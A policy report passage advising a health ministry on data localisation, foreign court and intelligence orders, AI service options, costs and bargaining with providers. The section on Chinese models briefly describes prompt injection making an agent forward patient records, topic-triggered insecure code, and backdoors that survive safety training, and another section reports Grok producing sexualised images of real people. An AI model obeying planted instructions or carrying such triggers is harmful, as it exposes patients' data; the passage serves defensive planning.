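Governments often defend localisation as a security measure. The companies in the OECD interviews disagreed, arguing that attackers can strike from anywhere, that security teams need to share information about threats across borders, and that a ban on foreign backups leaves data exposed to fires and floods. The companies have an interest in opposing localisation, but Ukraine's experience supports the last point. In 2022 it adopted a law that barred authorities from keeping important state data in clouds abroad. Within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion, the government allowed its registers and backups to move to foreign servers, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped it use their clouds.

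Keeping every copy of the data in one country increases the risk of losing it. A law that requires one copy at home but permits another abroad can reduce that risk, although each extra site needs protecting.

Localisation also makes chats easier for the state's own police and intelligence services to obtain. According to the OECD and the WTO, some governments adopt localisation laws partly for that purpose. Ferracane and colleagues found that countries with more restrictions on digital trade tend to have fewer political rights and civil liberties. Their count includes tariffs and website blocking as well as localisation, and the correlation does not show that either causes the other. It is still a good reason to ask who supports a localisation bill.

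For many patients, their own government is a more likely threat than a foreign one, since an American prosecutor is unlikely to care that a woman in a rural clinic had an abortion. The health ministry should therefore not support localisation of health chats until a law is in force requiring a judge's approval for every order, a safeguard the ministry already wants. If parliament requires localisation first and promises to add the safeguard later, police could have access to the local copies for years before it does.

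### Where the model runs

Chatbots complicate the usual distinction between storing data and transferring it. As with the data residency contracts described earlier, a law could keep saved conversations in the capital while every new message still went to a foreign data centre for the model to process, and was perhaps logged there.

A bill that covers AI should therefore specify processing as well as storage, and the official should ask each provider where the following happen:

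- the model reads the prompt and writes the answer
- automated systems and staff check for abuse
- connected tools, such as web search, handle parts of the prompt
- the company keeps logs and backups

Requiring all of this to happen in the country would probably make the leading chatbots unavailable there. The provider would have to install its model in the country on costly specialised chips, protect it from theft and hope that enough people used it. Providers and cloud companies have made such plans for countries with far more to offer. Crowell & Moring's *The Middle East's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security* describes a $10 billion partnership between Google Cloud and PIF, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and a data centre cluster in the United Arab Emirates that OpenAI is supporting. Microsoft has also signed a memorandum on exploring sovereign cloud services in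 Saudi Arabia, though PIF describes it as non-binding.

A smaller state should assume it will not get in-country processing unless a provider offers it in a signed contract, with a date. Without such a contract, a law requiring in-country processing would leave the ministry with only open-weight models run by local companies. That may suit the hospital, which already has one, but the nurses would lose the tool they use for referral letters unless the ministry gave them a replacement first.

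### Data embassies

A state that worries about war or disaster can also keep data abroad under its own law in a data embassy, a set of servers that the host country agrees to treat somewhat like a diplomatic mission.

Estonia created the best-known data embassy. Cyberattacks in 2007 knocked out banks, newspapers and government websites there, and in June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of critical state data in a data centre in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's authorities can't enter the premises without Estonia's permission. Monaco made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg in 2021. Each project needs its own agreement because, as EnterpriseAM notes, it is uncertain whether the 1961 Vienna Convention on diplomatic missions covers data centres.

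Gulf states now want to host other countries' data embassies. Bahrain passed a data embassy law in 2018, and Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025. The United Arab Emirates has made agreements with France and Italy, according to Computer Weekly, and has discussed one with India. In *Data embassies*, Nighat (2026) argues that these countries are selling sovereignty as a service and that their projects depend on American chips, clouds and software. Nighat makes a similar criticism of Estonia, which had help from Microsoft, Dell EMC and other companies.

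That criticism combines two risks. A supplier that withdrew its support could stop a data embassy from working, but a company that sold Estonia servers can't necessarily read what is on them. An American court would ask whether an American company could retrieve the files. If one could, the agreement with Luxembourg would help little, because the court could send its order to the company's headquarters without anyone entering the data centre. The agreement protects Estonia from Luxembourg's courts and police, and the extra copy preserves its data if it loses its own data centres.

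Location matters for that second purpose. Drone strikes hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf region in March 2026, and Nighat reports that airports froze and a stock market closed. A smaller state that chose a Gulf host would want another copy of its data elsewhere.

The ministry could consider a data embassy for backups of its health register and hospital records, where its own staff would run the system and hold the encryption keys. It would need a host country it trusted and money for upkeep, though sharing one with a neighbouring country might be cheaper. A data embassy would not cover the nurses' ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI holds under its own terms.

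### When a localisation law is worth passing

Parliament should first decide what it wants the law to do, since a different rule suits each purpose.

| Purpose | Rule to consider |
|---|---|
| Let regulators inspect company records | Guaranteed access, as in Denmark |
| Get evidence for domestic criminal cases | Clear orders for local companies and faster treaty requests, with a local copy as a last resort |
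| Keep foreign courts away from sensitive state data | A rule that only operators outside foreign control can retrieve it |
| Survive war or disaster | Copies in at least two countries |
| Protect people's data when companies send it abroad | Conditions on transfers |
| Build a domestic cloud industry | Public contracts or subsidies |

On this test, a localisation law is worth passing for a small set of records that the state holds itself, if a capable domestic operator exists and independent judges control access. Hospital records are a good candidate, and Australia's law on national electronic health records is a useful model because it requires storage in Australia but lets patients and registered doctors open the records from abroad. A general rule for consumer chatbots is probably not worth passing in a smaller state. If providers complied, American orders would still apply to the chats,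 and if they left, the public would lose the service.

The law should include a review after two years, and the ministry should record a baseline before the law takes effect. The clearest sign of failure would be nurses still using foreign chatbots on their own phones, because chats would be leaving the country as before and staff would have a reason to hide it. The ministry could ask about this in its anonymous staff survey. Other warning signs would be the regulator granting exemptions to nearly every applicant, or a foreign company buying the local data centre. If domestic police requests for chats rise sharply while nothing has changed for foreign requests, the law is working mainly as a surveillance measure.

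*Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) describes a method for recording which outside services popular websites load and where the responding servers are. The researchers found that companies broadly kept data in the EU, with some significant exceptions. An official could run a similar test on the AI services that ministries use, but it would show only the first server to respond and would miss any data the provider forwarded afterward.

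The last sign is pressure to repeal the rule. El Salvador used to require on-site storage of credit histories, but in 2025 it allowed cloud storage after trade talks with the United States, which opposes many of these laws. A government that would give up the rule in its next trade negotiation would make companies spend money complying for nothing.

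## Choosing AI services to limit what a foreign order can obtain

The health ministry can change the AI services its staff use without waiting for parliament. A foreign order can obtain only the chats that a company holds or can get, so a service is safer if its provider keeps less, or if no company involved is subject to a foreign court. The cheapest measures take a few weeks to set up, and the strongest may take a year.

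### Storing less

A business product gives the ministry more control than the nurses' free accounts. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise would let the ministry's administrators decide how long chats are kept. For software connected through its API, OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default, unless the customer has a zero data retention agreement.

That agreement covers the API and not the ChatGPT app, so the ministry would need its own web page where staff type questions. A ministry server would pass each question to the model and return the answer. The ministry could keep the chat history on that server or not keep it at all.

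OpenAI would then have no chats to hand over under an American warrant or to preserve on request. The 2025 order to keep deleted chats did not cover customers with zero retention. The arrangement also withholds the nurses' account data from OpenAI, which sees one ministry account and one server address instead of 2,000 names and phones.

But if departments share one ministry account, an agency that targets it can collect prompts from all of them. Zero retention does not prevent this, because a wiretap order or a Section 702 directive can make a provider copy prompts as they arrive.

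Civil courts can also order a company to start storing data. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to save user data that had only passed through its servers' memory. TorrentSpy's policy was not to keep such logs, and its servers were in the Netherlands. Rather than save the data, it blocked American visitors. Such orders are rare, but they show that a court can override a company's promise not to store data.

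The official should get written answers to these questions before signing:

- Which features store data anyway, such as file uploads or saved conversations?
- Does the provider keep prompts that its abuse filters flag?
- Does the cloud company underneath keep its own logs?
- Who can switch zero retention off, and will the ministry hear about it?

The ministry's server can also replace names and patient numbers with placeholders before it sends a prompt, and restore the originals in the answer. This limits what even live collection can obtain. The software will miss some names, though, and the remaining details may still identify a patient.

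### Holding the encryption keys

Cloud companies normally encrypt the files they store, but they also hold the keys, so they can decrypt the files for a court. A customer, such as a ministry, can ask to control the keys instead. This helps little if the key is stored in the cloud company's own key service, where the company may still be able to use it. The ministry is better protected if it keeps the key on a device on its own premises, so that the company has to request it whenever it opens a file. If the ministry refuses, a warrant served on the company obtains only encrypted files.

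The head office could protect its archive of old insurance claims this way, but not the claims it is processing today. A language model needs the readable text of a claim to summarise it, so the cloud company's computers briefly hold that text, and a log may capture it. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are far too slow for large models.

The official can test a supplier's offer by asking what happens if the ministry loses its key. If the supplier can restore access, it has another way to get at the data. If it can't, the ministry needs a second copy of the key in a safe place, or a fire that destroys the key could leave the archive unreadable.

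### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects text while a model processes it. The processor sets aside a sealed area of memory that even the machine's administrators cannot read. Before the ministry's server sends a prompt, it requests from the chip a signed statement identifying the program running there. If the program matches the version the ministry has approved, the server encrypts the prompt so that only that program can decrypt it, then sends it. Some AI chips now support this, so a whole model can run in sealed memory.

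The ministry then has to trust the chip maker and the program. If the program logs prompts, the sealed memory doesn't protect them, so someone independent must inspect the code. Physical access is another weakness. In 2025 researchers used a device that cost less than $1,000 to extract secrets from the sealed memory of current Intel and AMD server processors. A cloud company has physical access to its own servers, so it could do the same, although a court would have to order it to attack its own product.

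It is unclear whether an American court can do that. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew after it found another way in, so no higher court ruled on the question.

### Britain's secret order to Apple

British law lets the government order a company to keep the ability to read its users' data. Apple's iCloud storage service has an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, that creates and keeps the encryption keys on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the files even if it receives a warrant. In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, requiring it to keep the ability to read iCloud accounts. Companies may not reveal that they have received such a notice, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN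 Challenge*, and the public learned of Apple's notice only through a leak.

Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain that February and gave existing users a period to turn it off. This appears to have satisfied the notice, according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

The original demand would have covered iCloud users anywhere in the world, including the ministry's nurses, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. American politicians objected, and in August 2025 the US intelligence director announced that Britain had agreed to drop it (JURIST, *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*). Britain then issued a new demand that covered only British users, which Apple also challenged (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the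 UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*).

On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. It has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing is due in the first half of 2027. People outside Britain could still turn the setting on as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

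The British government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or post, and that online accounts should be no different. Investigators would still need a warrant to obtain files from each account, but the notice removed a protection from millions of people whom nobody suspected of anything.

The nurses kept the protection mainly because the US government objected on behalf of Americans. A smaller state cannot expect the same result when only its own citizens are affected. An AI provider that offers confidential computing could receive a similar notice and be unable to tell the ministry.

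The ministry can still watch for the effects. Its server should refuse to send prompts if the chip reports a program that the ministry has not approved. The contract should let the ministry leave without penalty if the provider withdraws a security feature. If a provider suddenly stops offering a feature in one country without explanation, the official should treat that as a warning.

### A local company running American technology

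In one arrangement, an American cloud company licenses its software to a domestic or regional company, which owns the data centre, employs the staff and holds the data. In France, S3NS, a subsidiary of the defence company Thales, runs Google's cloud technology this way. How well this protects the data from a foreign order depends on whether the American company's engineers can access it.

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sets useful tests for choosing a service in its standard *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022). Under the standard, a supplier from outside the EU must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data, including login records and system logs. If a technician the cloud operator has not vetted needs remote access, one of the operator's vetted staff must watch in real time and be able to block each action. The operator must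 also be able to inspect updates on separate machines before installing them.

The standard also requires the operator to be able to keep the service running without the supplier, using its own skills or at least two other companies. This is the hardest condition for a smaller state to meet. Yew and colleagues warn that companies selling "sovereign" clouds may end up defining sovereignty on their own terms, and they recommend measuring how much technology transfers to the buyer. The ministry could do this by asking how many of the operator's staff can repair a failed system without the American company's help.

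Updates are the weak point because the local company will have trouble checking millions of lines of new code, so a hostile change could get through. If the company refuses them, known security holes stay open. An American company may also decline to license its technology for a market this small.

### What a local model would cost

With the hospital's local model, no foreign company holds the chats, so there is no provider that a warrant, subpoena or Section 702 directive could compel to hand them over. But the ministry would have to pay for computers that sit idle at night and for people who can repair them.

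Suppose each of the 2,000 nurses drafts ten referral letters a day for 220 days a year, or 4.4 million letters in total. Each letter takes about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 500 of output. The head office processes 800,000 claims a year, each with 4,500 tokens of input and 500 of output. Altogether the ministry uses 15 billion tokens a year, 12.4 billion of input and 2.6 billion of output.

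For planning, the official could assume that a strong commercial model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A server with eight AI chips might cost $300,000, last four years, and use 10 kilowatts, including cooling, with electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Two engineers might together cost $100,000 a year. These are round assumptions, and the official should replace them with written quotes, since prices differ greatly between models and countries.

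| Yearly cost | Bought model | New local system | Extra server at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $76,000 | – | – |
| Servers | – | $150,000 | $75,000 |
| Electricity | – | $26,000 | $13,000 |
| Engineers | – | $100,000 | – |
| Total | $76,000 | $276,000 | $88,000 |
| Per million tokens | $5.10 | $18.40 | $5.90 |

The new local system has two servers, so the service keeps running if one breaks. It costs more than three and a half times as much as the bought model, and the ministry would have to use about 54 billion tokens a year to break even. The extra $200,000 is about $100 per nurse per year.

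The last column is more relevant to this ministry because the hospital already pays a domestic company to run a model. If that company can manage one more server without hiring, the cost is close to the bought price. The existing server would have to be the backup.

The comparison favors the local model in one way, because the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones, and a model that fits on one server may be further behind. A fairer comparison is with a cheaper commercial model. If that model cost a tenth as much per token, the commercial service would cost less than $8,000 a year.

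For referral letters the gap in ability probably matters little, because older models can easily draft a page from a nurse's notes. It matters more for long tasks, such as writing software or analysing a draft trade agreement. The official can measure the gap by taking 200 old cases, having both models write the letters, and asking doctors to grade them without telling them which model wrote which. The test should include the languages patients speak.

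Running the model locally also protects against losing the service, because a downloaded model keeps working if its developer withdraws it. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* reports that a leading American model was abruptly suspended in June 2026, nine days after the EU published its proposals for reducing dependence on foreign technology.

Ruohonen and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the share of a system that runs in a given cloud by the difficulty of leaving it, the extent to which foreign law applies, the probability of an incident and its impact. If everything runs on the organisation's own servers, that share is zero and so is the calculated risk. The formula is a fair way to compare cloud contracts, but it leaves out the risks of a local system. Foreign agencies can hack it, a small team may be slow to install security fixes, and domestic police can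 serve an order on the operator, which they could not do with OpenAI.

### Chinese models and publicly built ones

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Since the hospital's prompts would stay on its own servers, the risks come from how the model behaves.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. If the hospital's model could send email, an instruction hidden in an outside document might make it forward patient records, with no legal order involved. The agency has an interest in promoting American models, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. The risk is still serious enough for the hospital to test whichever model it chooses.

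CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that one DeepSeek model wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, and that later safety training may not remove the behaviour.

The hospital can limit most of this damage by running the model without an internet connection or the ability to send messages or change records. Its engineers should accept only model files that cannot run code when they load, and should check that the surrounding software doesn't send usage reports abroad. Staff should also expect slanted answers on Chinese politics, though these matter more to a foreign ministry than to a hospital.

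Publicly built models are an alternative. Two Swiss federal universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and documented the data, so anyone can examine how they made it, which is rarely possible with Chinese or American open-weight models. But Apertus is less capable than the best Chinese models. Singapore's government has developed SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages, and Yew and colleagues note that it has been praised for outperforming leading corporate models on Indonesian languages.

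Whether the hospital downloads DeepSeek or Apertus makes no difference to what a foreign order can obtain. The hospital should choose the model that does best in its own tests of quality and security, or the better-documented one if the results are close.

### What SecNumCloud requires of an owner

A government can also build these tests into its purchasing rules. Besides the technical tests, SecNumCloud requires a provider to have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. In addition to the overall limit on foreign ownership, it caps any single non-EU owner at 24% of the shares or votes. Non-EU owners may not have a veto or appoint most of the directors. The provider must also store and process customers' data in the EU and administer the service from there.

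These rules ensure that a provider has no parent company that an American court could order to hand over data. They are less clear about orders that reach a provider through its own foreign business, as the Ontario order to OVHcloud did. Propp notes in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) that OVHcloud publicly acknowledges complying with the CLOUD Act and similar foreign laws. A buyer should therefore ask what customer data a certified provider's foreign subsidiaries can access.

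France has found the standard hard to apply to everything. In 2023 its data protection authority and courts accepted that only Microsoft could run the Health Data Hub, which holds French residents' health records. France has since decided to move the hub to a French provider. France has several large cloud companies and still needed years to make this change, so a smaller state should expect to need longer or to depend on a foreign supplier.

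### What the EU's proposed law would test

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set common rules for the cloud services that public bodies buy. *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes it as an attempt to scale up ideas tested in SecNumCloud. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, so the details may change.

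| Level | Rule on foreign control | Who checks | Estimated share of public contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign-owned companies qualify if they are established in the EU and keep the data there | The provider | About 70% |
| 2 | Foreign-owned companies must prevent foreign access and foreign shutdowns | An independent auditor | About 20% |
| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the country | An independent auditor | Under 10% |
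| 4 | No foreign control of the company or its software | An independent auditor | About 1% |

The shares are the Commission's estimates, as Propp reports them. An American company's European subsidiary could still qualify for most contracts. The criteria do not cover chips or other hardware at any level, so a cloud running on American processors can reach level 4.

The most useful wording for other countries in the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is in its list of evidence for auditors. A foreign-controlled provider has to show that it is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for customers' data, tell the customer about any request, and confirm that it refused. The requirement to be unable to comply matches the American test of possession, custody or control, because a company that cannot get the data has nothing to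 produce.

An auditor may find this hard to establish. A parent company may be able to order its subsidiary to change the system, and that power could count as control. An American secrecy order could also prevent the provider from telling the customer. Propp thinks the proposal deliberately puts American companies in a difficult position, but doubts the conflict will be as troublesome in practice as it looks, since earlier EU laws against foreign orders have had little effect.

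The proposal also deals with the problem in the OVHcloud case. From level 2 up, a European provider would have to separate itself from its foreign subsidiaries. Auditors would check that a subsidiary has no access to customers' data and cannot instruct European staff to disclose it.

### Whether a smaller state can copy these rules or rely on them

A smaller state can copy the wording, but the ownership limits may leave it without a single bidder. It also needs auditors who can tell whether a supplier's claims are true. The contract terms in SecNumCloud are easier to borrow because they do not depend on having a domestic industry. The ministry could require its supplier to:

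- list every outside company that can access the data
- report within a month any change that affects its protection from foreign law
- let the ministry leave without penalty if it loses that protection
- return all the data in a documented format

It could add the Commission's "unable to comply" test, which applies to suppliers of any nationality. A purchasing rule based on what a company can retrieve is easier to justify than one based on the company's nationality, though the United States objects to some of these rules too (see the next step).

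Relying on European certification would save the ministry the cost of auditing, because it could choose from a public list of approved services. According to the text circulated by the Council of the European Union, the proposal would create this list, and auditors would review each listed service at level 2 or above every year.

But the EU's tests protect Europeans from the law of non-EU countries, so they would not protect the ministry from the law of EU countries. A French provider with the highest rating would still have to answer French courts and intelligence agencies. The proposal would require providers to tell customers about foreign requests, but only customers that are European public bodies, so the ministry would have to write the same duty into its own contract.

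European certification might not help the ministry's domestic suppliers either. The company that runs the hospital's model would count as foreign under the proposal. It could reach level 3 only if the Commission approved its country, and approval would require an EU adequacy decision and a market open to European cloud services, among other conditions.

### The ministry's choice

The official should start with the nurses because their accounts are the most exposed. A ministry web page connected to a zero-retention model could replace their free accounts within weeks and would stop most police and civil demands. The page could later switch to the hospital's system without the nurses having to learn anything new.

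The head office can keep its regional cloud for now if the supplier agrees to zero retention and the ministry holds the keys to the archive. The claims should move to the hospital's system if the extra server costs about as much as the estimate in the table. Drafts for the drug-price talks should go on the local system from the start, even if its answers are worse, because a foreign intelligence agency could collect them from any American service as staff type them.

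The plan is failing if nurses go back to ChatGPT because the approved tool is slow, or if the local operator has gone months without installing a security fix. The official should repeat the blind test every six months, because staff will go back to using ChatGPT on their phones if the gap in quality widens.

The table shows what each measure does if the ministry has set it up properly. With any of them, a domestic court can still order the ministry or its local operator to produce any data they keep.

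| Measure | US warrant for stored chats | US subpoena for account data | US civil order to keep chats | Wiretap or Section 702 directive | Foreign order to remove the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention through the ministry's own page | Stops it | Reveals only the ministry's account | Usually stops it | No protection | No protection |
| Keys held by the ministry | Protects the archive only | No protection | Protects the archive only | No protection | Protects the archive only |
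| Confidential computing | Stops it if no readable copy exists elsewhere | No protection | Usually stops it | Makes it much harder | The ministry's server may detect the change |
| Local company on US technology | Stops it if the US company has no access | Same | Same | Same, except through a hostile update | Risk of a hostile update |
| Certified European cloud | Stops most | Stops most | Stops most | Stops most, but European agencies have their own powers | A European state might order it |
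| Local open-weight model | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it, but agencies can still hack | Stops it |

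## Bargaining with a provider and its home government

The ministry can move its own staff to safer services, but most people in the country will keep using ordinary ChatGPT accounts. To change how OpenAI treats their chats, the government has to persuade the company and may also have to deal with the US government. The minister wants to send OpenAI a list of demands, but the official should first work out which ones the company is likely to accept.

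### When a provider gives in

Leverage is the ability to make a provider or government change its conduct because refusing would cost it more. For a provider, the comparison is roughly this:

*cost of complying + cost of the precedent < profit lost if the state blocks the service + fines the state can collect*

A provider has a reason to comply if it would lose less by complying than by refusing. The precedent counts as a loss from complying because other countries may ask for whatever one country gets. Fines count as a loss from refusing only if the country can collect them, so a $5 million penalty against a company with no office, bank account or paying business customers there may be worth nothing.

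The table applies this to a country with a million weekly users, each worth $2 a year in profit, and to one with 100 million. All the figures are invented.

| Illustrative yearly figures | Publish legal orders by country, 1 million users | Store and process all chats locally, 1 million users | Store and process all chats locally, 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | $0.1 million | $30 million | $60 million |
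| Cost of the precedent | $0.5 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| **Total cost of complying** | $0.6 million | $50 million | $80 million |
| Profit lost if blocked | $2 million | $2 million | $200 million |
| Collectable fines | 0 | 0 | $50 million |
| **Total cost of refusing** | $2 million | $2 million | $250 million |
| Likely result | Complies | Refuses | Complies |

The precedent in the first column assumes that 25 other countries ask for the same figures, at $20,000 each.

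The provider will also consider how likely the state is to block the service. If it puts the chance at one in four, the expected loss in the first column falls from $2 million to $0.5 million. Complying would cost $0.6 million, so the provider refuses even this cheap demand. Italy's regulator was believable in 2023 because it had already ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data.

No government knows the real numbers. Many users pay nothing and cost the company money, so a small market may bring no profit today, although the company may value its future growth. Some blocked users would keep using the service through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location. The formula is still useful for ranking demands. If a demand would require OpenAI to break American law, for example by ignoring warrants, the cost of complying includes contempt fines at home, which would outweigh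 the value of any smaller state's market.

A demand that costs the provider little can still cost the state that makes it too much if the United States retaliates. Suppose the country sells $500 million of goods a year to the United States, which responds to the demand with an extra 10% tariff. If exporters absorb half the tariff, they lose $25 million a year, more than ten times what OpenAI earns in the country.

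### Four demands and how they ended

| Case | Demand | Threat | Provider's response | Home government's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Stop Grok making sexual images of real people | Block until safeguards are in place | Limits for all users on X, then assurances to both governments | No prominent threat to either, but a public warning to Britain |
| Nigeria, Meta, 2024–2025 | Stop sharing WhatsApp data without consent, and pay fines | Fines of about $290 million | Appealed, warned it might withdraw, then negotiated | No prominent threat over this case |
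| Canada, OpenAI, 2026 | Report dangerous users to police sooner | New legislation | Lowered its threshold for reporting | No prominent objection |
| Canada, digital services tax, 2024–2025 | Pay 3% of revenue from Canadian users | Collection under tax law | Lobbied; Google charged advertisers a fee | Broke off trade talks until Canada gave up the tax |

Only the Canadian demand on OpenAI directly concerned AI chats. The other cases show what happens when a state makes demands on the same kind of company, and the tax case shows most clearly what a home government can do.

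#### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In early January 2026, users were getting Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. People mostly used Grok through Elon Musk's social network X. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. Malaysia's regulator had already sent X and xAI notices demanding stronger safeguards, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). When the reporters asked xAI for comment, they got an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies."

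On 14 January the company announced that Grok on X would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the change applied to all X users, including paying subscribers. The Philippines announced its own ban a day later.

Malaysia lifted its restriction later in January after X confirmed that the required measures were in place. The regulator did not name the measures but promised continuous monitoring, according to the national news agency, Bernama (2026). Indonesia restored access on 1 February after X submitted a written commitment with concrete steps. An Indonesian official called this "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

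Two days later, Reuters published a test in which nine of its reporters had prompted Grok after X announced its limits. The chatbot still sometimes produced sexualised images, even when the reporters warned that the people shown did not consent (Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026)). Both governments had reopened access relying on the company's assurances, which were at least partly wrong.

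The changes X did make are also hard to attribute to the two blocks. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation in the same week, with a possible fine of 10% of worldwide revenue, and authorities in the EU, India and France were scrutinising Grok too. The new limits covered everyone on X, so they could have been a response to any of these. Indonesia, with more than 280 million people, isn't a smaller state, though Malaysia, with about 35 million, is closer to one.

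The demand was easy for X to meet, because it covered only one feature, which was already embarrassing the company and which no American law required it to keep. Both countries could also act fast because they had blocked websites for years over pornography and gambling, as Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University explains (Trajano (2026), in *Grok*). The ministry's country would need both the legal power and the technical means to block a service before it could make such a threat, and it may have neither.

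Washington's sharpest public reaction was to Britain, which was considering a ban on X itself. A State Department official, Sarah Rogers, said that "nothing is off the table" if Britain went ahead, and the options reportedly included barring British officials from travelling to the United States (Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk’s X*). The Southeast Asian blocks ended within about three weeks.

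#### Nigeria and Meta

In July 2024 Nigeria's competition regulator fined Meta $220 million, largely for sharing Nigerians' WhatsApp data with Facebook without proper consent. The advertising and data protection regulators together added about $70 million in fines. A tribunal upheld the largest fine in April 2025. Meta then told a court that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to avoid the risk of enforcement.

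The regulator dismissed Meta's threat to leave as an attempt to turn the public against it, and pointed out that Meta had paid much larger sums in Texas without making such a threat. Facebook and Instagram stayed online. By October 2025 Meta and the data protection regulator had told a court that they were close to settling.

Nigeria had two advantages. It has more than 200 million people, and local businesses pay Meta for advertising, so a court could try to intercept those payments. Few citizens of the ministry's country pay OpenAI, and those who do probably pay by card through a company abroad.

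Meta's warning also shows that a provider can use the formula against a state. If small traders depend on Instagram to find customers, a shutdown hurts the government's voters, and the company can hope they will blame the regulator.

#### Canada and OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided the chats did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk.

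Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa and was disappointed that they brought no substantial new safety measures. Within days the company promised to report worrying accounts sooner and to set up a direct contact with the federal police. It said that under the new rules it would have reported the attacker's account.

Canada was asking OpenAI to disclose more chats, while the health minister wants less disclosure. OpenAI could easily agree because eight people had died, a refusal would have been indefensible in public, and American politicians were asking for the same kind of reporting. Since OpenAI wanted to comply, the US government did not need to defend it.

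American law probably still limits the promise. The Stored Communications Act's emergency exception allows providers to disclose chat content only to American agencies (see the step on requesting data). If the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI can give Canadian police a name directly but may have to send the conversation through the FBI. The contact in Canada could therefore receive a warning without the evidence behind it.

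#### Canada's digital services tax

Canada's tax, passed in June 2024, took 3% of what large technology companies earned from Canadian users. It applied back to 2022, so American companies faced a first bill of about $2 billion on 30 June 2025. Canada argued that these companies made money from Canadians and paid little tax in Canada, while Washington argued that the size thresholds singled out American firms. Google had already begun adding a 2.5% fee to advertisements shown in Canada, so part of the cost fell on Canadian businesses.

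Canada could collect this money, because the companies have offices and customers there. Judged only by the provider's side of the formula, Canada should have won. But on 27 June President Trump ended trade talks with Canada over the tax, and on 29 June the Canadian government announced that it would repeal the tax. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. The talks resumed, but on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods to 35%.

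Canada's experience is discouraging for smaller states, since Canada is one of the world's ten largest economies. It also shows that conceding does not necessarily settle a dispute for good.

### Why the visible successes mislead

Many news stories describe governments forcing technology companies to change, but most are less useful to an official than they look. If OpenAI refuses a government's written request, neither side has a reason to announce it. The stories therefore come mostly from states that already had a large market, a shocking case or both.

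Companies also tend to offer as concessions changes they were about to make anyway. Both sides then have an interest in calling the result a victory, because the minister can announce a firm stand and the company gets its service back. It is unusual for anyone to check afterwards, as Reuters did when it tested Grok.

None of the providers in the successful cases had to disobey its own government, and the Belgian and Brazilian orders described earlier do not suggest that a smaller state could make OpenAI refuse an American warrant.

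### Washington's campaign against data sovereignty

The US government has been trying to stop foreign rules on data before they become law. On 18 February 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable telling them to oppose "unnecessarily burdensome regulations, such as data localization mandates". According to a Reuters report carried by CP24, *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026), diplomats were also to track proposals to restrict data flows and to promote the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which the United States, Japan, Canada and others set up in 2022 to support the flow of data between countries alongside privacy protection.

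Rubio argued that such laws raise costs and cybersecurity risks, limit AI and cloud services, and give governments more control, which can undermine civil liberties and enable censorship. He also accused China of bundling attractive infrastructure projects with data policies that help it spy. He is partly right, since firms expect localisation to cost them money, and a copy on a local server is easier for the state's own police to seize.

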